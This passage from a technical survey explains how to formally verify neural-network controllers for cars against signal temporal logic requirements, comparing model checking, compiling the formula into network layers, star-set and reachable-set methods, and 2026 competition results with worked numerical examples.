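One of the test models has two self-driving cars. STLmc took 559 seconds to prove a formula of the form G[3,10] F[5,15] p for the linear version of this model, over 40 time units and with a margin of 0.5. It took 5.5 seconds to refute G[0,4](p → F[2,5] q), which has the same form as the cruise-control requirement, for the polynomial version. Finding a violation was generally faster than proving that none exists.

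None of these models contains a neural network. One could add a ReLU controller as constraints on the mode switches, but a controller that issues a command every 0.1 s would need about 50 switches for 5 s of driving. At N = 20, the check would cover at most 2 s.

Wright and Stark (2020), in *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, judged that whether Bae and Lee's approach or computing reachable sets performs better depends heavily on the system. The project's later comparison supports this for one car model with trigonometric equations. STLmc proved a safety property in under a minute, while Flow\*, a reachability tool, did not finish within the 60-minute limit.

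### What is feasible in 2025 and 2026

Hosseini and colleagues extended bounded model checking to all of LTL for neural controllers, including controllers with memory, whose internal values become part of the state. Their tool combines unrolling, loop search and invariants. Before calling the MILP solver, it computes bounds on the neurons and fixes every δ that those bounds determine. On simulated control tasks, it checked bounded formulas up to ten times faster than earlier methods and also proved properties over unbounded time.

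MILP still scales poorly to large networks, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop*. Their algorithm keeps the unrolled loop but replaces the MILP solver with bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs. It can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable at some step, which also tightens the bounds on nonlinear dynamics. It can check that every trace reaches a goal in time while avoiding unsafe states, and each trace may arrive at a different step. Nested formulas such as the cruise-control one would need further work.

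The largest published sizes depend heavily on the problem. Aurora's slow-down proof involved only 240 ReLUs across its five copies and took hours, probably because it had to cover arbitrary histories. The exact analyses by Hashemi and colleagues, described earlier, used small starting sets and covered 53 to 60 steps and thousands of ReLUs. A horizon of about 50 steps, or 5 s of driving, is therefore realistic for a small controller and a narrow starting set.

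### Replaying a counterexample

A violating trace from the solver applies only to the encoded model, so the engineer should test it before retraining the controller. To do this, the engineer keeps only the starting state and any unknown inputs, such as the lead car's braking, and recomputes everything else with increasingly realistic software.

| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
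| The violation vanishes when the real network runs with the same plant model | Solver tolerance, a replaced activation function or an encoding error | Fix the encoding |
| It persists there but vanishes with more accurate car dynamics | Error in the plant model | Improve the model near this trace and verify again |
| It persists but relies on impossible behaviour by another driver | Missing assumption | Add a limit to the unknown input |
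| It persists throughout | The controller, or a requirement that no controller could meet | Replay it with full braking |

The check in the last row replaces the network's commands with the hardest braking available, to show whether the car could have met the requirement. The roadworks car starting at 20 m/s could have, because braking at 8 m/s² slows it to 12 m/s after one step, so the fault is in the controller. If full braking had also failed, the engineer should have changed the deadline or the starting set.

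If the car's real brakes are 15% stronger than the model's, the replay gives 20, 14.25 and 11.8 m/s, and the violation is an artefact of the model. But if they are 15% weaker, a start at 18 m/s, which the solver had proved safe, ends at 12.6 m/s. Replay can only expose false alarms, because it never tests the starting states for which the solver found no violation. The proof therefore still needs a bounded disturbance in the plant model.

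A solver can return any violation that fits the constraints, including a marginal one. With a MILP solver, the engineer can instead search for the trace with the largest violation, which is less likely to be a rounding artefact. Excluding the starting states near the first violation and running the query again also helps. If another violation appears far from the first, retraining on the first trace alone probably won't be enough.

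A trace from a failed induction step may begin in a state that the car never reaches. If a bounded search from the real starting set reaches that state, the violation is genuine. If the search finds nothing, the state may still be reachable in more steps, so the engineer has to find an invariant that excludes it or treat the property as unproved.

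## Compiling an STL formula into the network

Neural network verifiers accept ReLUs but not temporal operators. A ReLU network can compute the STL robustness of a trace, so Hashemi and colleagues turn the formula into extra layers, called STL2NN, and attach them to the end of the unrolled closed loop. These layers need no training because their weights follow directly from the formula. The combined network takes a starting state and returns the robustness of the resulting trace. Proving that the closed loop satisfies the formula then means proving that this robustness is positive for every allowed starting state.

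### Minimum and maximum from ReLUs

Apart from the margins of the predicates, robustness involves only minima and maxima. Two numbers x and y lie equally far from their midpoint, so

min(x, y) = ½(x + y − |x − y|),  max(x, y) = ½(x + y + |x − y|)

Any number v equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), and its absolute value is ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). Substituting these gives

min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

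max(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

For x = 3 and y = −1, the four ReLUs return 2, 0, 4 and 0, so the minimum is ½(2 − 0 − 4 − 0) = −1 and the maximum is ½(2 − 0 + 4 + 0) = 3.

A check like this is worth running on any implementation because the published formulas contain slips. In the lemma in Hashemi and colleagues' paper, two of the weight matrices for the maximum are in the wrong order. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses the same trick for a different property, but its printed formula for the maximum halves x + y and not |x − y|. The formula gives 1 instead of −1 for max(−1, −5), so a verifier using it could accept an "or" when both sides are false.

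The four-ReLU version also does unnecessary work. Hashemi and colleagues' layers may contain linear neurons that simply copy their input, and with those a single ReLU is enough:

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y),  max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

In the longer version, two of the ReLUs only reconstruct x + y. If x + y can change sign, an exact verifier must needlessly consider both signs, and an approximate one loses precision.

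### The tree for the cruise-control formula

The robustness of G[0,50](q < 10 → F[0,3] q > 12) is the minimum, over k from 0 to 50, of

max( q(k) − 10, q(k) − 12, q(k+1) − 12, q(k+2) − 12, q(k+3) − 12 )

STL2NN computes this as a tree of pairwise operations. For each k, two levels of maxima find the highest of the four response margins, and a third level compares it with the trigger margin q(k) − 10. Six levels of minima then reduce the 51 scores to 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. These nine levels match the nine layers that Hashemi and colleagues report. For the short trace scored by hand earlier, with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, the tree computes min(1.0, 0.5) = 0.5 and then min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4.

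Comparing the 51 scores in pairs keeps the network shallow, because it takes six levels instead of the 50 needed to compare them one after another. Doubling the number of scores would add only one level with pairing, instead of 51. The depth of STL2NN therefore grows with the logarithm of the trace length, although each nested operator adds its own levels.

The tree for this formula has 254 minima and maxima, or 1,016 ReLUs in the four-ReLU version. The term q(k) − 12 is always less than q(k) − 10, so it can never be the largest term, and dropping it leaves 203 operations in eight levels.

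STL2NN needs all 54 states of the trace at once, but an ordinary unrolled network passes on only the latest one. Hashemi and colleagues therefore add linear neurons that copy the earlier states forward. Each state has six numbers, so the network widens from 6 values at the input to 324 after the last step. They call it a trapezium network because of this shape. It has 265 layers for the closed loop and nine for the formula.

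### Star sets

To find the range of the output, Hashemi and colleagues use star sets, which Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, apply to ReLU networks. A star is a set of points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,  with Cα ≤ d

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d limit how far the set extends along them. A layer's weighted sums change c and the v's but leave the inequalities unchanged, so this step takes little computation compared with the ReLUs.

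Take the earlier example in which every car recovers in time, but some do so at step 2 and others at step 3. The starting states differ in a number a between 0 and 1, and the response margins are 0.5 − a at step 2 and a − 0.3 at step 3. As a star, this pair of margins has centre (0.5, −0.3), direction (−1, 1) and the constraint 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. Its maximum is

a − 0.3 + ReLU(0.8 − 2a)

The ReLU's input changes sign at a = 0.4, so exact analysis splits the star there. For a up to 0.4, the score is 0.5 − a and lies between 0.1 and 0.5. For larger a, it is a − 0.3 and lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The exact range is therefore 0.1 to 0.7, which proves that every car recovers.

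Approximate analysis keeps a single star. It replaces the ReLU's output with a new variable z and adds three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ 0.8 − 2a,  z ≤ 0.8 − 0.8a

These describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. A linear program then finds the lowest and highest values of a − 0.3 + z, which are again 0.1 and 0.7. Here the approximate analysis gives the exact range without splitting the starting set.

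Minima can lose more precision. Suppose two margins, x and y, vary independently between 0 and 1. Their minimum can't be negative, but the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x − y) to be as high as 0.5 when x = y = 0, so the computed minimum can be as low as −0.5. An "always" can lose precision in this way when the time step with the lowest margin varies between starting states.

Exact analysis can double the number of stars at every ReLU that can switch, so N ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ stars. Tran and colleagues note that the actual number is usually much smaller. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their exact method, run on several processor cores, was about 19 times faster than the SMT solver Reluplex, and their approximate method was about 118 times faster. However, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes exact analysis as often infeasible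 for very large networks.

The two methods also differ in what a failed proof means. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, the documentation of a tool that implements both, an exact star that overlaps the unsafe region contains a real counterexample, but an overlapping approximate star leaves the result unknown. The exact method can also return every violating starting state, because each final star keeps its inequalities on α, and adding "robustness ≤ 0" to them describes those states. An engineer can then see how much of the starting set leads to violations.

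Star sets work for other piecewise-linear activations too. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, give both versions for functions such as hard tanh, which can represent a limit on the braking command. Star sets also work well with linear plant models. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, write the car's state and the braking command in terms of the same α's, so each state stays matched with its own command.

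### Results on reach-and-avoid tasks

Hashemi and colleagues tested the construction on several closed loops. Only the exact method could prove the property on the two-dimensional reach-and-avoid task mentioned earlier.

A three-dimensional task had the same outcome. Computing the exact range, 0.00576 to 0.00581, took 1,903 seconds. Computing the approximate range, −0.0308 to 0.0136, took only 43 seconds, but that range is almost 900 times wider.

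Another experiment shows how the formula affects the amount of computation needed for verification. A moving point must visit up to four regions in order, and each formula after the first adds or changes one requirement. The controller and plant model have eight ReLUs each, and the starting set is the same for every formula.

| Visits required | Last time window | Steps | Formula layers | Exact robustness range | Time |
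|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions 1, 4 | 20 to 24 | 32 | 10 | 0.1033 to 0.2000 | 78 s |
| Regions 1, 2, 4 | 12 to 16 | 35 | 16 | 0.1033 to 0.1735 | 1,955 s |
| Regions 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 to 9 | 35 | 18 | 0.1032 to 0.1462 | 2,369 s |
| Regions 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 to 10 | 36 | 18 | −0.3271 to 0.1040 | 1,023 s, rejected |

Adding region 2 made the analysis 25 times slower, although the trace grew by only three steps. The slowdown is probably due to the larger number of possible schedules. The first formula allows 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of visiting times, and the second allows 4 × 6 × 5 = 120. The third allows only 96 because its last two windows are short, but it takes slightly longer to analyze than the second, so the number of schedules predicts analysis time only roughly.

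The last two formulas differ by a single time step in the final window. The controller satisfies one from every starting state but violates the other from some. The margin of 0.1032 did not indicate this because it doesn't measure timing.

Splitting the starting set into pieces can help when the exact method is slow. The 60-step test with 25 pieces, mentioned earlier, requires the state to stay inside a series of shrinking regions. The pieces took 4.3 hours in total, and the lowest robustness was 0.18. The slowest piece took 3,199 seconds and the one next to it took 28 seconds, so the time for one piece is a poor guide to the rest.

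### Whether the cruise controller had to do anything

The cruise-control formula almost certainly holds vacuously, because a robustness of 15.9 m after a trigger would require an impossible jump in q.

This is an inference from the published numbers, and Hashemi and colleagues don't mention it. A simple calculation supports it, assuming that the controller always commands zero acceleration and that there is no air drag. In the worst starting state, the gap is 79 m, the lead car travels at 32 m/s and the own car at 30.2 m/s. The lead car's braking builds up towards 2 m/s², so over 5 s it covers 139.5 m while the own car covers 151 m. The gap is then 67.5 m, which is 15.2 m more than the trigger distance of 52.3 m.

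| Controller, in the model without drag | Robustness range |
|---|---|
| Always commands zero acceleration | 15.2 to 38.5 m |
| Trained network, exact analysis | 17.1 to 39.0 m |

A controller that does nothing would therefore pass with almost the same score, so the proof, though correct, gives little evidence that the network learned to keep its distance.

The 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers uses the same starting set with a different network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that all four tools proved that the gap stays at or above 10 + 1.4v for 5 s, so the trigger never fires there either. One of the tools assumed that the controller reacts continuously. The proofs took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, so this vacuity test is fast enough to run before compiling the full formula.

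A better starting set would have smaller gaps. With the own car at 30 m/s and the lead car at 32 m/s, the trigger fires within 5 s from any gap below about 62 m if the own car holds its speed. Starting gaps of 52 to 62 m test whether the network brakes early enough to avoid the trigger. To guarantee that the trigger fires, some gaps must be below 52 m. No ordinary car can meet the 0.3 s deadline from those gaps, so the engineer would also have to lengthen the deadline.

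### Sampling with a Lipschitz bound

Exact star analysis doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as tanh. For these, Hashemi and colleagues evaluate the robustness at selected starting states and use a Lipschitz constant L to bound it at the states in between. The robustness at two starting states differs by at most L times the distance between them.

The method divides the starting set into box-shaped cells and computes the robustness at every corner. Let r be the lowest corner value in a cell.

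- If r is negative, that corner is a counterexample.
- If the cell's diagonal is shorter than r/L, the robustness is positive everywhere in the cell.
- Otherwise, the method cuts the cell into smaller ones and tries again.

For example, if r = 0.3 and L = 0.5, the diagonal must be shorter than 0.6. A square with sides of 0.5 has a diagonal of 0.71 and fails. Squares with sides of 0.25 have a diagonal of 0.35 and pass if r and L stay about the same.

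The condition is stricter than necessary. Every point in a box lies within half a diagonal of its nearest corner, so a diagonal shorter than 2r/L is enough. The square with sides of 0.5 would then have passed. In two dimensions, skipping one round of cutting leaves a quarter as many cells to check.

Finding L is the hard part. Hashemi and colleagues compute an upper bound on it with convex optimisation. If the bound is ten times too high, the cells have to be ten times smaller in every direction.

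The first test used a small tanh controller and plant model, with a 19-step formula that requires visiting two regions in order. None of the four initial squares passed. After these were cut into 16, eight passed, and cutting the other eight into 32 smaller squares completed the proof, in 90 seconds overall.

Larger examples were much slower. For a linear plant whose equations change over time, each of 64 cells took about six minutes. For a quadrotor with a learned plant model, most of the 64 cells took about 40 minutes, but some took far longer, which raised the average to about 125 minutes. The total was roughly 133 hours, although the cells could run in parallel. Only three of the quadrotor's six state variables varied at the start, so halving every side of a cell produces 8 new cells. The cruise-control starting set has four dimensions, so the same split produces 16.

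Hashemi and colleagues' method worked only when the plant model was linear or a neural network. They present it as suitable for arbitrary nonlinear plant models, but they got no conclusive results for general nonlinear differential equations because the bounds on L were too loose.

### What the proof leaves out

Both methods verify the formula only at the sampled time steps and require linear predicates. A rectangular no-go region meets this requirement because staying outside it is an "or" of four linear conditions. A minimum distance from a pedestrian in any direction is not linear, so the engineer would have to replace the circle around the pedestrian with a polygon that contains it.

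The learned plant model is a bigger concern. Hashemi and colleagues don't bound the difference between the learned model and the equations that generated its training data. In the three-dimensional task, the property holds by less than 0.006, so a small prediction error could reverse the result.

The cruise-control results give a rough idea of how large the prediction error is. The lowest robustness is 17.1 m with the linear equations, which leave out drag, and 15.9 m with the learned model, whose training data included it. Drag changes each car's position by only about half a metre over 5 s, so at least half of the 1.2 m difference is probably prediction error. An error of this size is harmless when the margin is 15.9 m, but the linear version is still better evidence because it doesn't use a learned plant model.

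When no usable equations exist, a statistical bound may be the best option. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) combines reachability analysis with conformal inference, which uses prediction errors on held-out runs to decide how much to enlarge the computed sets. The guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than for every trace. The method also allows for some difference between the data-collection and operating conditions.

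### Using the construction with newer verifiers

A verifier can store all the cases in a single set instead of listing thousands of stars. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to record whether each ReLU is on or off. The size of the exact set then grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of ReLUs that can switch. Much of the computation moves to the final check, which has to search over the binary variables much as a MILP solver does. The method can limit the set's size by replacing some ReLUs with triangle relaxations.

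STL2NN should also work with bound-propagation verifiers. Hashemi and colleagues suggest this, and they used CROWN, a bound-propagation method, to bound the neurons in their tanh example. Li and colleagues note that alpha-beta-CROWN now has minimum and maximum as built-in operations, so the engineer may not need the ReLU versions. Junnarkar and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove limits on how strongly disturbances affect a controlled system, with the conditions written as minima and maxima. The regions they certified were up to 78 times larger than those from a matrix-inequality method they derived for comparison. These results are encouraging, but the proofs cover one time step, and the cruise-control formula needs 53.

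The best approach is probably to compile only part of the formula. An "eventually" benefits from compilation. In the example with a between 0 and 1, a verifier that bounds the two response margins separately has to split the range. If the engineer compiles the maximum, replacing the ReLU with the line 0.5(0.8 − 2a) gives a lower bound of

a − 0.3 + 0.4 − a = 0.1

which proves the property in one pass. An "always", on the other hand, is better left uncompiled, because the verifier can prove each time step separately and avoid the precision lost in the minima. For the cruise-control formula, the engineer would remove the six levels of minima and ask for a proof that all 51 remaining outputs are positive.

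No one seems to have published a test of this combination on an STL formula for driving. The cruise-control benchmark, with smaller initial gaps and a deadline that a car can meet, would be a good first test.

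## Evaluating the formula on reachable sets

Bounded model checking and compilation both put the formula and the controller into one query. A third approach handles them separately. A reachability tool first computes a sequence of sets that together contain every trace from the starting set, and a second program then evaluates the formula on those sets. This works for plant models and activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, and the sets can also cover the time between samples. The same sequence of sets can be used to check any number of formulas.

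The second program evaluates each predicate on a whole set of states. The verdict is true if every state satisfies the predicate, false if none does, and unknown if only some do. When the program combines verdicts, "true or unknown" is true, "false and unknown" is false, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown.

### Two traces that arrive at different steps

Suppose a closed loop has only two traces, and the requirement is F[3,4](q > 12), with q = gap − 1.4v as before.

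| | q at step 3 | q at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Trace B | 11.6 | 12.6 |

Both traces satisfy the requirement, but at each step the set contains one value above 12 and one below. The predicate is therefore unknown at both steps, which makes the formula unknown too.

These sets are already exact, so computing them more precisely wouldn't help. They don't include information about which value at step 4 follows which value at step 3. A third trace with q = 11.6 at both steps would violate the requirement but leave the sets unchanged, so no method that uses only the sets can rule it out.

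An "always" over a single predicate doesn't have this problem, since every trace has to satisfy the predicate at every step. The problem affects "eventually", "until" and "or", and the implication in the cruise-control formula is a form of "or". Suppose one car trips the trigger at q = 9.8 and recovers to 12.1 three steps later, while another stays at 10.5 throughout. Both comply, but the verdict is unknown because the first reachable set isn't wholly above 10 and none of the later ones is wholly above 12. This can easily happen when the starting set straddles the trigger distance.

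### Reachset temporal logic

*STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced a separate logic for the second stage, called reachset temporal logic (RTL). Its basic statement, A p, means that all states in the current set satisfy p. The method divides time into alternating points and open intervals, 0, (0,c), c, (c,2c) and so on, with one reachable set for each. It then rewrites the STL formula as statements about these sets.

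How the rewriting is done affects what the method can prove. Take the formula (p ∧ X r) ∨ X p. Putting A in front of each predicate gives

(A p ∧ X A r) ∨ X A p

which requires the states at the next step either to satisfy r without exception or to satisfy p without exception. The same formula can also be written as (p ∨ X p) ∧ X(p ∨ r), which becomes

(A p ∨ X A p) ∧ X A(p ∨ r)

If all states satisfy p at the start, some states at the next step may satisfy p and the others r. Roehm and colleagues therefore turn the formula into an "and" of "or"s, then collect all predicates about the same time under one A. This form can get very long when operators are nested, as the earlier count of 14,641 clauses suggests.

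They prove that, for formulas in sampled form, the RTL check fails only if some sequence of states drawn from the sets violates the STL formula, so the result is as good as the sets allow. In the two-trace example, the sequence 11.6, 11.6 violates the formula, so RTL can't prove the requirement.

Their test case is a car that must not block a crossing. It has to keep its speed at 10 or more until it has covered a distance of 10, within two seconds:

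v ≥ 10 U[0,2] x ≥ 10

Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula on them took another 0.15 seconds. The test used an ordinary vehicle model with no neural network.

### Tracking the starting states

Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, solve the two-trace problem for linear systems by tracking which initial state each reachable state came from. They use zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraint is that every coefficient α lies between −1 and 1. A linear system changes a zonotope's centre and directions but not its α's, so one choice of α's identifies a single trace across all time steps.

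The two traces above can serve as the ends of such a set. Let q be 12.1 + 0.5α at step 3 and 12.1 − 0.5α at step 4. Trace A has α = 1 and trace B has α = −1. The requirement fails at step 3 when α ≤ −0.2 and at step 4 when α ≥ 0.2. The formula is violated only if the requirement fails at both steps for the same α. No α meets both conditions, so the formula holds for the whole set.

This still works if the computed sets are somewhat too large. If q may be off by up to e at each step, the failing ranges grow to α ≤ −0.2 + 2e and α ≥ 0.2 − 2e, which don't meet until e reaches 0.1.

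In general, the failing α's form polytopes. An "or" intersects them, because a trace has to fail every alternative, and an "and" takes their union. Disturbances get their own α's at every time step. The algorithm begins with a single time step as long as the formula's horizon and then does the following:

1. If no α's fail the formula, it returns "safe".
2. Otherwise it checks the negated formula. If some choice of α's is certain to satisfy the negation, it returns that trace as a counterexample.
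3. If neither check succeeds, it halves the time step and starts again.

Kochdumper and Bak prove that this ends with the right answer unless the system lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula.

In one test, a robot must visit one region within four seconds, be in a second region exactly six seconds later, and avoid a third throughout. The whole reachable set is never inside the first region at any one moment, so RTL can never prove the task, however small the time steps. The new method proved it in 2.89 seconds. It also settled twelve problems with 48 to 1,000 state variables in under a minute each. The specification narrowly held in six of these and narrowly failed in the other six, and RTL proved none of the six that held. On a toy system, the new method took 0.25 seconds, while the SMT-based tool STLmc took 1,462 seconds.

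The same method can narrow down what other drivers might do. In one example, a car travels at about 30 m/s towards a no-passing sign, and its driver may accelerate at up to 9 m/s² in any direction. The algorithm removes every behaviour that breaks the traffic rules, as well as positions that are still legal but from which the car can no longer return to its lane in time. This leaves the autonomous car more room to plan, but it assumes that the other driver obeys the sign.

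None of these systems contains a neural network. Star sets carry the α's through a ReLU controller in much the same way, which is why the compiled formula could prove the property in the earlier example, where cars recover at different steps. For nonlinear systems, the failing regions have curved boundaries, and Kochdumper and Bak expect the checks to become considerably harder.

### Four verdicts and early stopping

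A verdict of "unknown" can mean that the computed set is too coarse, which calls for more precision, or that the tool hasn't computed the relevant set yet, which calls for continuing the computation. *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) separates these cases by adding a fourth verdict, "inconclusive", for times that the analysis hasn't reached.

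To combine verdicts, the method replaces "inconclusive" first with true and then with false. If both replacements give the same result, that result is final. Otherwise, the combined verdict is inconclusive. For example, "unknown and inconclusive" is inconclusive because replacing "inconclusive" with true gives unknown, while replacing it with false gives false.

The formula check can then run alongside the reachability tool and stop it early. In the paper's introductory example, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second. The requirement is F[0,5](x > 1). After 1 second the verdict is inconclusive. The slowest trace passes 1 after about 1.67 seconds, so by 1.8 seconds the verdict is true, and the tool can skip the remaining 3.2 seconds. The analysis can stop early if an "eventually" formula is satisfied or an "always" formula is violated. Proving the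 cruise-control formula would still take at least the full 50 steps.

Early stopping matters most when a car has to check its plans while driving. Lercher and Althoff simulated an autonomous car in the middle lane of an interstate, with another car about to move into that lane ahead of it. The car had two candidate plans for the next five seconds, staying in its lane or moving to the right. It had to avoid other vehicles for four seconds and settle in the right lane for at least one:

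G[0,4](no collision) ∧ F[0,4] G[0,1](in right lane)

The method rejected the first plan after computing one second of reachable sets and approved the second plan after computing four seconds. A simple feedback rule steered the car, again without a neural network.

The extra verdict also makes failures easier to interpret. For a bouncing ball, one true property came out as "unknown", and shortening the time step from 0.01 to 0.002 seconds made it provable. The RTL checker had returned "false" for the same property, which it does whenever it can't find a proof.

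The method still requires all traces to satisfy an "eventually" at a common time, so it returns unknown for the two-trace example. Lercher and Althoff suggest analysing different parts of the starting set separately. If the example is split at α = 0, the half with positive α is wholly above 12 at step 3, and the other half is wholly above 12 at step 4. Two parts are enough here, but the number can grow quickly when several starting quantities are uncertain.

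### Refining only the sets that matter

Making every time step smaller wastes computation if only a few of the sets cause an unknown verdict. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, attach to each unknown verdict a list of the sets responsible for it. The lists move up through the formula with the verdicts. If one side of an "or" is true, the method drops the list from the other side, because the "or" is true regardless. At the end, it halves only the time steps of the listed sets and recomputes those sets. A special marker indicates that the analysis has to run for longer.

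They tested this on an oscillator with a formula close to the cruise-control one:

G[0,1]( G[0,2] ¬p ∧ (r → F[1,2] w) )

The formula requires the state to stay out of region p and, whenever it enters r, to reach w between one and two seconds later. Over starting times from 0 to 7 seconds, the formula was at first undecided for a total of 4.5 seconds, which refinement reduced to 0.5 seconds.

For one starting time, the method took 0.76 seconds, compared with 16.1 seconds for Lercher and Althoff's approach in the tool CORA. Part of that difference comes from the software. When Besset and colleagues programmed an incremental approach in their own tool, it took 4.15 seconds, so the refinement itself gives a speed-up of about five.

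Smaller time steps locate an event more precisely in time, but they can't show which states at different times belong to the same trace. This method therefore also returns "unknown" for the two-trace example, unless the starting set is split.

The same group has since applied the approach to a car driven by a neural network. In *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026) check a two-part requirement. Whenever the car is in one region during the first 6.7 seconds, it must be in a second region at some moment between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds later. The car must also be in the first region at some moment between 5.2 and 5.7 seconds after the start. Including the second part is good practice because without it, the first part would hold vacuously if the car were never in the first region during those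 6.7 seconds.

The car's steering and throttle responses are uncertain and follow a normal distribution. Because a normal distribution has no upper limit, the method cannot prove the formula for every possible response. It finds a range of responses for which it can prove the formula and computes the probability that the real response falls in that range. This guaranteed that the formula holds with a probability of at least 0.853, while random simulation estimated the true probability at about 0.98. The guarantee is far too low for a safety requirement, but proving the formula for further ranges would bring it closer to the true probability.

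| Method | Proves the two-trace example? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| RTL (Roehm and colleagues) | Only after splitting the starting set | Vehicle model, no network |
| Tracked starting states (Kochdumper and Bak) | Yes | Linear systems, no network |
| Four verdicts (Lercher and Althoff) | Only after splitting | Lane change and others, no network |
| Targeted refinement (Besset and colleagues, 2025) | Only after splitting | Oscillator, no network |
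| Probability bound (Besset and colleagues, 2026) | Only after splitting | Car driven by a network |

### Enclosing a loop that contains a network

All of these methods take the reachable sets as given, so in principle they can use the output of any tool that encloses the reachable states of a network-controlled loop. In every control period, such a tool first encloses the commands that the network can give for the current set of states, and then encloses all the motions the car can make while it holds those commands.

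As described earlier, the bounds grow quickly if a tool tracks the ranges of state and command separately. A Taylor model avoids this for smooth functions. It is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. Suppose a car is x metres off its lane centre, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and a one-neuron controller corrects this by 0.5·tanh(x) per step. Over this range, tanh(x) is within 0.004 of x − x³/3, so the new offset is

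0.5x + x³/6, give or take 0.002

and lies within ±0.273 m. The true limit is 0.269, and separate ranges would give 0.73.

Tools combine such representations in different ways:

- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the car and zonotopes for the network.
- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose points are polynomials in the α's, which lets the sets have curved boundaries.
- CROWN-Reach joins the linear bounds of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to Taylor models of the plant.
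- POLAR uses Taylor models throughout and approximates smooth activation functions by polynomials.
- NNV relies on star sets.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Four of these tools took part in the 2026 competition for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. The table gives the proof times that Sasaki and colleagues report for the benchmarks closest to vehicle control.

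| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car driving to a target, 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | no result | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no result | not proved |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 32.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no result | not proved |

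The cruise-control times are encouraging, though the trigger never fires on this benchmark. The network in the second row has 500 neurons, and the car must reach a small target from a starting position known to within 0.05 in each coordinate. The car reaches the target only at the last moment, so JuliaReach split the starting set into 21 pieces and evaluated the final set at exactly 10 seconds.

In the navigation task, the robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end. The two controllers have the same size and differ only in their training, which used single points for the first and whole sets of states for the second. CORA took almost seven minutes on the first controller and about two seconds on the second, while CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. Anyone who can still influence the training should probably try that before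 looking for a faster verifier.

On a pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property, while immrax found a violation. Both results are correct because the tools model the control loop differently. immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the others hold each command for 0.05 seconds, and the property is true only when commands are held. immrax's cruise-control proof also assumes continuous updates, so it may not apply to a controller that holds its commands.

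Frequent control updates also make verification difficult. One benchmark balances a pole for 10 seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, so the network runs 500 times. CORA verified it only after shrinking every range in the starting set to 40% of its size. No tool could verify the spacecraft-docking benchmark as stated, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit.

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The competition reused its 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools proved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach got faster. None of the requirements combines a trigger with a deadline. Most are that the state must avoid a region or end up in one, so the tools didn't have to handle cars that respond at different steps.

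### LTL through an automaton

For LTL, the traditional approach translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads which predicates are true at each step and moves between a few states. Take a car in a parking garage that must pass the ticket gate, then reach its bay, and never hit a pillar:

F(gate ∧ F bay) ∧ G ¬pillar

The automaton has one state for "nothing done yet", one for "gate passed", one for "bay reached" and one for "pillar hit", which it can never leave.

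To verify a system with finitely many states, a model checker builds the automaton for the negated formula, runs it in step with the system and looks for a run that the automaton accepts, which would violate the original formula. If the plant is continuous, combining it with the automaton gives a hybrid system that changes mode whenever a predicate's truth value changes. Kochdumper and Bak describe reachability analysis of such systems as difficult and often very conservative. Roehm and colleagues add that the combined system typically becomes too large to analyse, which is one reason they transformed the formula and left the system unchanged.

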